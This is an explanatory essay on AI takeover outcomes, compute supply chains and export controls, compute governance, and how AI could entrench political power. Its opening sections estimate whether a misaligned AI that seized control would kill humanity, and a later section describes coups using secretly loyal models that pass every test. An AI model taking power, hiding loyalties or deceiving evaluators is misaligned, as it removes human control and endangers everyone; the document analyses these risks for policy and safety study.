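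People could also bargain for themselves while they still had some power. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI that tried to use people for their atoms would have to fight them, overcome the laws that protect them and lose the trust of other AIs, all to get materials that are abundant elsewhere. This argument is good while AI systems are only somewhat stronger than people. It is weaker if a single AI could kill everyone before anybody noticed, as Yudkowsky expects, because the distrust of other AIs would then be the only deterrent left.

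Christiano thinks war between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. AI systems as a group gain very little by moving faster, but one system can greatly increase its share. If two rivals' economies double every month, the one that pauses for a month to build shelters ends up half the size of the other. An AI might also kill people during the takeover if it were too weak to be sure of winning otherwise, but that reason would mostly disappear once it was secure. Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agrees with Christiano, argues in the discussion of Soares's post that several superintelligent guards for every person would not take many more resources than keeping the people alive.

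### How likely extinction would be

Greenblatt turns these arguments into rough probabilities, all assuming that misaligned AI has already taken over. He estimates an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive and an 80% chance that a slight motive is enough, which gives a chance of about 70% that people are spared for this reason. After some adjustments, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. Including deaths in the takeover and AI that actively wants to harm people raises the chance of extinction to about 25%, and on average about half of all people die. In a later comment, Greenblatt was more pessimistic about industrial expansion, estimating a 35% chance that it would kill more than half of humanity.

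MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Greenblatt's figures would give only 25% even if a takeover were certain, so the two sides disagree about more than how likely AI is to seize power. They seem to disagree most about whether AI would have any motive to spare people. None of these numbers comes from data, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

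People have lost control in all of Greenblatt's scenarios, including those where everyone lives. Greenblatt therefore thinks that whether extinction is 10% or 90% likely after a takeover should make little difference to what people do now. Shulman objects to treating survival and extinction as interchangeable, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets distant galaxies.

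### Comparative advantage

People could also lose access to resources without a takeover, if AI outbid them. Some economists hope that comparative advantage would prevent this. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose a robot can make 100 chairs or 20 lamps in an hour, and a person can make one chair or one lamp. The robot's owner gives up five chairs for each lamp the robot makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person trades lamps to the owner for three chairs each, the person gets three chairs an hour instead of one, and the owner gives up two fewer chairs per lamp than if the robot had made it.

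The same numbers also cap the person's wage. The owner will never give more than five chairs for a lamp, and the robot can make five chairs in three minutes. If robots are so scarce that they rent for $1,000 an hour, the person can earn up to $50 an hour. The economist Noah Smith relies on this kind of scarcity when he argues that people will keep well-paid jobs. But if factories build robots until the rent falls to $1 an hour, the person can earn at most five cents an hour, or $150 for 3,000 hours of work a year.

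Food could become more expensive at the same time. Feeding one person takes roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland. Solar panels on that land might supply 20 kilowatts on average, worth about $12,000 a year at $70 per megawatt-hour. If the panels and their upkeep cost half of that, a farmer would have to pay $6,000 a year in rent to outbid the solar company. According to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, Smith accepts that people could lose their jobs if they had to compete with AI for something scarce, such as energy. Putting panels in deserts and on rooftops would delay the competition for farmland, but an economy that doubled every year or two would use up those sites fairly quickly.

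The usual precedent is horses, which presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after engines arrived, but their work no longer covered the cost of their keep, and their numbers collapsed. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people would fare better. Tabarrok's earlier *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* concedes that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not a wage they can live on. It is optimistic because people differ enough from AI to specialise and trade with it, and because the human owners of AI will spend their gains on things other people make. This argument is plausible while people own the AI, but it gives no reason to expect the same spending from an AI that owns itself.

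Comparative advantage also assumes that the stronger party has to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that nobody needs to pay people they can force to work, or whose resources they can take. If nobody used force, whether people became poor would depend mostly on what they owned. A person with nothing to sell but lamps could not afford the 2,000 square metres of land, while someone who owned that land could collect $6,000 a year from the solar company for as long as the courts upheld their ownership.

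## Who controls AI resources and what leverage that gives

The owner of something scarce can charge for it or refuse to supply it. Different companies and countries have this power at different stages of the AI supply chain, so nobody can build a leading data centre without the cooperation of several others.

| Stage | Main holders | Approximate share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
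| Manufacturing of the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all |
| AI compute, by owner | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% |
| AI compute, by country | United States, China | 72% and 10% |
| Refining of strategic minerals | China | Leads in 19 of 20 |
| Electricity generation | China, United States | A third and a seventh |

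The figure for the five companies' share of compute is Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. The share had risen from 63% in early 2024. The split by country comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and it covers chips sold since 2022 and includes those China makes itself.

Chip design is less concentrated than chip manufacturing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, an average of almost 6 million a quarter. But Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom, which shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Google holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that TPUs make up three quarters of Google's compute. A customer unhappy with Nvidia can go to Google, but TSMC makes both companies' chips.

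China's large electricity supply helps it run less energy-efficient chips. It does not let China cut off power to American data centres, because countries rarely send electricity far across borders.

### Owning, renting and cutting off supply

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using in December 2025:

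| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6 to 0.7 million |

Together they used about 6 million, less than a third of the world's total. Most of the rest ran other companies' models, recommended videos and advertisements, or served cloud customers.

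A company that rents out compute can refuse to renew a contract, or offer the chips to someone who pays more. Google competes with Anthropic and also supplies it with compute. Contracts limit what Google can do in the short run, and it would lose a very large customer if it stopped supplying Anthropic. Anthropic has also reduced its dependence on Google by renting from Amazon and, more recently, SpaceX.

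A chip maker such as Nvidia can cut off only new chips, so its leverage takes longer to work. But if the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, the share held by a company that could buy no more chips would fall to a third of its former level after one year and a ninth after two.

Governments can overrule all of these companies. The United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, including nearly all advanced chips, because the factories that make them use American equipment. It has also relied on allies. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. The Bank of Finland's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (BOFIT, 2026) reports that compute is scarce in China because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted exports of chipmaking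 equipment.

### How the American chip controls have changed

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell China chips above a certain performance. The main measure is

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores about 15,800, well above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, scores only about 2,400. But the H20 reads its memory faster than an H100, which matters a great deal for inference because a model must read its weights repeatedly to produce text. A limit on arithmetic alone therefore restricted training much more than inference.

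US export rules for AI chips have changed repeatedly since the start of 2025. That January, the Biden administration required licences to export advanced chips to almost anywhere in the world. The rule also covered the weights of closed models, which developers do not publish, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The Trump administration soon said it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 it extended licence requirements to the H20, but it relented in July. China then restricted H20 imports.

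In January 2026 Washington went further and opened the way for sales of the much stronger H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. Sellers must show that the exports will not reduce the supply available to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) also describes a 25% tariff on advanced chips that enter the country on their way to foreign customers. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, but these chips are made in Taiwan and must pass through the United States for testing, so officials can tax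 them as imports.

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing held back most of the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts Nvidia's licensed sales at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chips.

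Those 600,000 chips equal about two thirds of the compute that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce in 2026. China's government evidently accepts a worse shortage today so that its own chip makers have customers. This choice weakens the common argument that America should sell chips to China to keep it dependent, since a country that fears dependence can refuse to buy. It also means American controls do not explain all of China's present shortage.

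The day before Nvidia's announcement, the Commerce Department tightened a different part of the rules. Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent them in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security had reminded sellers in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences, but this did not stop those companies from renting chips that someone else owned.

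The new US rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), foreign data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt. Alibaba and ByteDance, which run some of China's largest shopping and video services, are also among its leading AI developers, so the rule's effect will depend on how well officials can tell what rented chips are being used for.

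The rule could still change. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi's meeting on 19 November did not resolve the disputes over AI chips and export controls.

### Smuggling

In a typical smuggling scheme, a company in a third country buys servers, claims it will use them there, then passes them to brokers who send them to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists allegations from indictments and news reports that cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, seemed to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Megaspeed says it complies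 with all applicable laws.

To estimate the total, analysts have to guess how much smuggling has gone undetected. If half the chips in these allegations reached China, and that half makes up a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total is about 560,000 H100-equivalents. If it makes up 80%, the total is 176,000, and if it makes up 10%, the total is 1.4 million. Epoch AI's model of diverted chips gives a median of 530,000 and a similar range. A separate estimate, based on the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each one sells, gives 700,000. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

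China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although it could also have other causes, such as goods that passed through Malaysia without being counted as its exports.

### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

Estimates of China's compute vary with what they include. The chips that China bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025 equal about 1.2 million H100s, or 6% of the world's total. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips raises this to 1.9 million, or 9%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts compute that Chinese companies rent abroad and reaches 2.8 million, about an eighth of the total, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second analyst at ChinaTalk estimated how much compute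 China's AI services would need and got nearly the same number, but warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

If the 2.8 million figure is right, OpenAI alone was using more than 60% as much compute as was available to all companies in China combined. The largest Chinese sites are also much smaller than the largest American ones. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

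These comparisons do not show how much compute China would have had without the controls. Chinese AI companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones anyway, because they earn far less. Epoch AI estimates that the AI revenue of the six leading Chinese firms is about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. But Chinese companies bought nearly $18 billion worth of H20s while these were available, and they pay well above the normal price for smuggled chips, which is good evidence that they wanted more than they could get.

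### Whether China can replace foreign chips

Critics argue that export controls help Chinese chip makers by removing their strongest competitor. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that Chinese chip production grew faster as the controls tightened, and suggests that scarcity encouraged many of the efficient methods used in China's open models. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%. Morgan Stanley projects that Huawei will take 62% of the market for domestic AI chips in 2026, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*.

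But a company can gain market share without producing much compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's best chip is half as fast as an H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei's total output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% using the estimates most favourable to Huawei.

About a third of those 1.5 million chips rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and half use slower memory. China's own high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic memory supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

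China's memory makers are expanding quickly, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by the end of the decade. The speed of each chip would then be the main limit. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment therefore seem to restrict China more than the ban on finished chips, because they limit what it can make for itself. Selling finished chips would relieve the shortage much sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. They would roughly double the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate. In the longer run, having enough imported chips might slow China's efforts to develop its own, which may be why Beijing has left so many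 in Hong Kong.

### Distillation as a substitute for compute

A developer that is short of chips can also save compute by distilling a stronger model. Suppose it asks a leading model a million difficult questions and gets 10,000 tokens of working for each. At $50 per million tokens, these 10 billion tokens cost $500,000. Training a model that uses 100 billion weights on them takes

6 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

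This is less than a ten-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Most of the saving comes from experiments the developer can skip because the stronger model's developer has already found out how to teach it to reason.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes one American official who says Washington considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it only one factor among several. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

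Distillation weakens chip controls less than it may seem to. A Chinese developer still has to train a good base model first, and it needs as many chips as anyone else to serve its users. It also depends on continued access to a better model. But chip export controls can't prevent distillation, since the questions and answers travel over the internet. American companies have to detect the accounts used for it, which is difficult when someone spreads a million questions over thousands of accounts.

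### China's controls on minerals

China's power over minerals comes from its refineries. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them. Foreign manufacturers had to explain what they would use the material for, and officials could delay an application without formally refusing it. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week.

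Rare earths give so much leverage because factories need small amounts of them to make expensive products. A manufacturer cannot sell a $40,000 car that lacks $50 worth of magnets. It would pay ten times as much for them, but higher prices do not help much when one country has nearly all the refineries.

In October 2025 China announced a broader rule modelled on American chip controls. Foreign companies would have needed its permission to export many products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. China also planned to review each request for materials used to make advanced chips. It suspended the rule a few weeks later as part of a trade truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027.

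The United States began easing its controls on the H200 soon after that truce. The threat to rare earth supplies may have contributed, but Nvidia had also spent months lobbying for the change, so nobody outside the negotiations can say how much the threat mattered.

Mineral controls hurt sooner than chip controls, because a factory uses up its stock of magnets within weeks, while a data centre can use its chips for years. But their effect may also fade sooner, because a new refinery, though it takes several years to build, is still easier to build than a rival to ASML. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and reduced China's share of its supply from about 90% to 60% over the following decade. In 2025 the American government guaranteed the mining company MP Materials a minimum price for ten years, so that Chinese producers could not drive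 it out of business by selling more cheaply.

The 2025 controls most clearly hurt car makers. AI companies seem to have suffered little, since the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year. A longer embargo could still slow them down through the equipment they depend on, such as chipmaking machines and gas turbines, whose blades need yttrium coatings.

### Why governments regulate compute

Governments can also use control over chips to regulate AI developers in their own countries. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because large amounts of it are detectable, governments can deny people access to it, and it can be counted. The supply chain is also concentrated, so regulators have to deal with only a few suppliers.

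Large training runs are harder to hide than algorithms, which can fit on a memory stick. To finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 30% of peak speed, a developer needs about 39,000 H100s. The chip's manufacturer would notice an order of that size, and the electricity company would notice the chips drawing around 58 megawatts.

Regulators could check roughly where a chip is. A computer at a known location sends the chip a signal that only that chip can answer correctly. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. This could show that a server sold to Malaysia was no longer there, but not what its chips were doing.

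### Training thresholds and caps

Under a training threshold, developers must follow extra rules if they train a model with more than a certain amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risks. Developers must test these models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

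Training takes about six operations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights therefore takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, just below the European threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 20 trillion, which is above it.

Some proposals would forbid training runs above a fixed amount of compute. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one. A much stricter draft treaty, published by MIRI researchers the same year, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take more than six years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an unregistered group of chips could not easily break the ban by itself.

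Any fixed compute threshold gradually becomes less effective as software improves. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take only 10^25 in about two years. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, that drop would take one year. It could take three and a half years if small training runs benefit as slowly as Gundlach and colleagues found. Distillation adds to the problem, because a developer that copies an ability from another model may never come near the threshold.

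Regulators therefore have to decide whether a threshold should cover every model with a certain dangerous ability or only the most advanced models. The first goal requires them to keep lowering the threshold, which will bring in more and more developers, while the second requires them to keep raising it, because the largest training runs grow several-fold each year. The European law lets officials designate models below the threshold as risky, but this helps only if they find out what those models can do.

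### Spreading out training and moving to inference

Developers could try to avoid detection by spreading a training run across many small sites. The main difficulty is communication between the sites. Copies of a model with 100 billion weights have to exchange about 200 gigabytes each time they synchronize, which takes almost half an hour over a connection of one gigabit per second. DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, worked well in small tests with 500 times less communication. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train INTELLECT-1 on three continents, but that run used only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of California's threshold.

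Spreading a training run across many small sites makes the computing harder to spot, but the developer still has to buy the chips. A 10^26 FLOP run in groups of 16 H100s would need about 2,400 sites and 39,000 chips. A regulator that tracked sales would have a good chance of noticing a purchase that large, though a worse chance if the buyer used chips sold before tracking began. Distributed training is therefore a better way to evade limits on the size of a data centre than limits on the total number of operations in a run.

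Inference is harder to regulate this way, because a finished model can become more capable by reasoning for longer or running more copies. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof probably needed about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s at peak, less than a tenth of what Aguirre's limit on running a model would allow. A limit low enough to prevent it would also stop ordinary services that answer millions of simple questions. Cloud companies could ask what their largest customers are doing, but chip use would be little help in checking the answers, because 10,000 agents looking for a proof use chips in much the same way as 10,000 looking for software vulnerabilities.

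These objections suggest that compute works best as a first filter for regulation. A regulator can use it to decide which companies to inspect, and then test those companies' models.

### Rules that favour large companies

Regulation depends on concentration and can also increase it. A licence that costs $20 million in staff, testing and security would add 2% to the expenses of a developer that spends $1 billion, but double those of one that spends $20 million. Exempting small developers through a compute threshold reduces this problem, at least until cheaper compute lets more of them exceed it. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $230 million. If the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.5 each year, the same run will cost about $30 million in five years.

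Export controls can also favour the largest American companies, which already own most of the world's AI compute. The November 2026 rule requires licences for chips sent to five countries, including Malaysia, but exempts American companies that operate data centres there. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for permission when Microsoft or Google does not. The exemption makes the rule easier to enforce, because the American government can punish its own companies more readily than foreign ones. It also gives the American government more influence over what people in those countries can do with AI.

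### The American bills of late 2026

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

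The proposals in Congress differ most in what they require before a model causes harm. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties by acting in ways the developers did not intend.

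The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Capping compute would be one way to enforce such a limit, since officials can count chips more easily than they can measure capability. But a cap on training compute alone would still let capabilities grow through better software and more inference, so the regulator would also need to keep testing models.

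Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, and models could then do tasks 32 times as long as they could when the law passed.

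## How control of resources could become lasting political power

A company that controls scarce chips loses its leverage once someone builds a rival supply. Political power lasts longer if its holders can stop anyone from taking it away. Nobody has managed this permanently, partly because rulers and rich families have always depended on other people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. If AI and robots could replace those people, a small group or a single country might keep control indefinitely.

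### Income moves from workers to owners

Owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and company shares, have historically received 20% to 40% of income in rich countries, and workers the rest. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would push the owners' share towards 100%. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn better returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because extra machines were of little use without extra workers, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots would end this correction by doing the work that extra machines once needed people for.

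Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of it, income would become as unequal as wealth, which would exceed the highest national figure for income on record, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to exceed even 0.75, because poorer Americans hold about half of their wealth as housing, and ordinary houses don't help produce robots or chips.

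Differences in saving would compound much faster if automation raised the return on capital. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one reinvests 90% of its income while the other reinvests 60%. At a return of 5% a year, the thriftier family is 1.3 times as rich as the other after 20 years. At 50%, which might be possible in an automated economy, it is almost nine times as rich.

Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines for their low-wage, underused workers to use. Income from natural resources would not make up for this soon, since it is only about 5% of the world's income.

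Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital owners' share of income could rise a lot but doubts that it would reach 100%. Unless machines can perfectly replace people at everything, the share could reach 100% only if capital kept growing for ever, and people stop adding capital when the return no longer covers their costs. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete, and savers want a 3% return on top of that, every new machine must earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist.

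An automated economy could probably meet that condition for a while. Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year already allows for physical wear and construction delays. Subtracting another 0.25 for obsolescence leaves 0.34, far more than the 0.03 that patient savers want. Shortages of land or sunlight would eventually lower the return, so Albrecht may well be right about the endpoint. But workers could lose most of their share of total income long before then. If total wages stayed the same while income from capital started at a third of the total and doubled every year, workers' share would fall from 67% to 6% in five years.

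Competition between AI companies would not prevent this. If several companies sold equally good AI, its price would fall towards its cost. But much of the saving would go to the owners of the factories and land where the AI was used, and the lower price would not restore anyone's wages.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if they can make everything for everyone. Thompson also expects people to keep paying for work by other people, and finds it implausible that such capable AI would still be subject to today's property laws. Sharing what the robots make would prevent poverty, but people who live on what the owners choose to give them would have little power over the owners. Thompson's doubt about property law is more serious, because voters can change the law.

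Trammell and Patel think that redistribution would become easier under full automation, as long as democracy lasted. Governments would no longer have to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less fair than wages. Concentrated income would therefore become lasting power only if governments failed to tax it. That might happen because the owners lobbied against the taxes, or because the government stopped answering to voters for reasons of its own.

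### Governments that no longer need their citizens

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could remove governments' reasons to invest in their people. A government that depends on taxes and soldiers needs healthy, educated and cooperative citizens, which gives them bargaining power. Drago and Laine compare a future government living on income from AI to one living on oil. Binder makes the same comparison and warns that "full automation could make every state a petrostate".

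Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. But countries with oil might have been authoritarian anyway. To address this, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely on oil or minerals.

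Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did begin to hinder democracy around the end of the 1970s. Foreign companies had taken most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s and began collecting the money themselves. If this explanation is correct, the danger comes from money that goes straight to the government. A heavy tax on AI companies, which many people propose as a remedy for inequality, would supply that kind of money.

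Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power is stronger than the evidence that it causes established democracies to fail. By analogy, much would depend on the institutions a country had when it stopped needing workers.

The comparison with oil states may also understate the problem, because those states still need soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse an order, while AI might replace them too. On the other hand, people can keep political influence without being economically useful. Pensioners in rich democracies neither work nor fight, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. This example is only partly reassuring, because pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to grow old themselves, and they live in states that still depend on those workers.

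Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep "real power" even if nobody needed their labour, because the ability to cause destruction can also give them power. If many people could engineer a virus, for example, the rich would have to take their wishes into account. This would be a very dangerous way to protect democracy, since the threat works only if some people are able and willing to carry it out. Laws and courts that the government cannot easily overrule would be much safer, but they depend on people or machines to enforce them.

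### A small group commands AI in place of people

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how someone could use AI to seize a state. They note that even dictators rely on people who can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers might not fire on a crowd, and officials might leak a plan or go on strike. AI systems that surpassed human experts and controlled robots could replace these people.

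AI systems might openly obey one leader. For example, an army might buy combat robots during an international crisis and train them to follow both the law and the president, without specifying which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order from the president.

The head of an AI company who had replaced the staff with obedient AI could also order that AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Military robots built with those models might pass every test and later take part in a coup. When Forethought published the analysis, planting such a loyalty took so much technical work that it would have been very hard to hide from colleagues, but if AI did the research, there would be no human colleagues to notice.

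A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to hack the army's robots or develop weapons in secret. The group would not have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

These scenarios require AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, and those that involve loyal robots also require armies to deploy the robots widely. The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A reader in the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters could not easily use other people to control it, because most people would oppose the coup. The AI might then take power for itself. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but it would make a reckless one more dangerous to everyone else.

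The state's existing power is a strong defence against a company that tries to seize power. Police can arrest an executive, and a government can take over a data centre or cut off its electricity. But the state's power also makes it easier for a head of state to seize lasting control, since the army's robots would probably already have orders to obey them. Tighter government control of AI companies could therefore reduce the danger from executives while increasing the danger from heads of state.

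Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would make it harder for a small group to keep advanced abilities to itself. But if the best open model were six months behind and METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a company's private model could still do tasks about three times as long as the open model could. The company could also run far more copies, because publishing a model's weights does not give others the chips to run it. A longer lag or faster progress would make open models less useful as a defence.

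### One country outgrows the rest

Suppose a country with a tenth of the world's output doubles its output every year, which a fully automated economy might manage, while the rest of the world stands still. The country overtakes everyone else combined when

0.1 × 2^t = 0.9

so t = log₂ 9, or just under 3.2 years. If the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, this would take only seven weeks longer. What matters much more is when other countries start doubling too:

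| Other countries start doubling after | Leader's share of world output from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 18% |
| 2 years | 31% |
| 3 years | 47% |
| 4 years | 64% |
| 5 years | 78% |
| 10 years | 99% |

Binder notes that a two-year lead gives a country four times the production it would otherwise have. That is a large military advantage, but the leader in this example still has less than a third of world output. A ten-year lead is also hard to imagine without interference from other countries. By then the leader would produce about 100 times as much as the whole world does today. If its energy use grew in proportion and came from fuels, waste heat alone would warm the Earth by about 1°C, giving other countries an urgent reason to intervene.

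Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a case in which growth itself speeds up as an economy gets larger. If the growth rate is proportional to output, then

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60% of the world's output and another with 40%, and k is 0.1. At first they grow by 6% and 4% a year. After 16 years the larger group produces 93% of everything. The formula reaches infinity soon afterwards, so it can hold only until physical limits slow growth.

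This calculation assumes that the two groups do not trade with each other. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if the countries in the rest of the world traded freely among themselves, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output at the start. Forethought considers this possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

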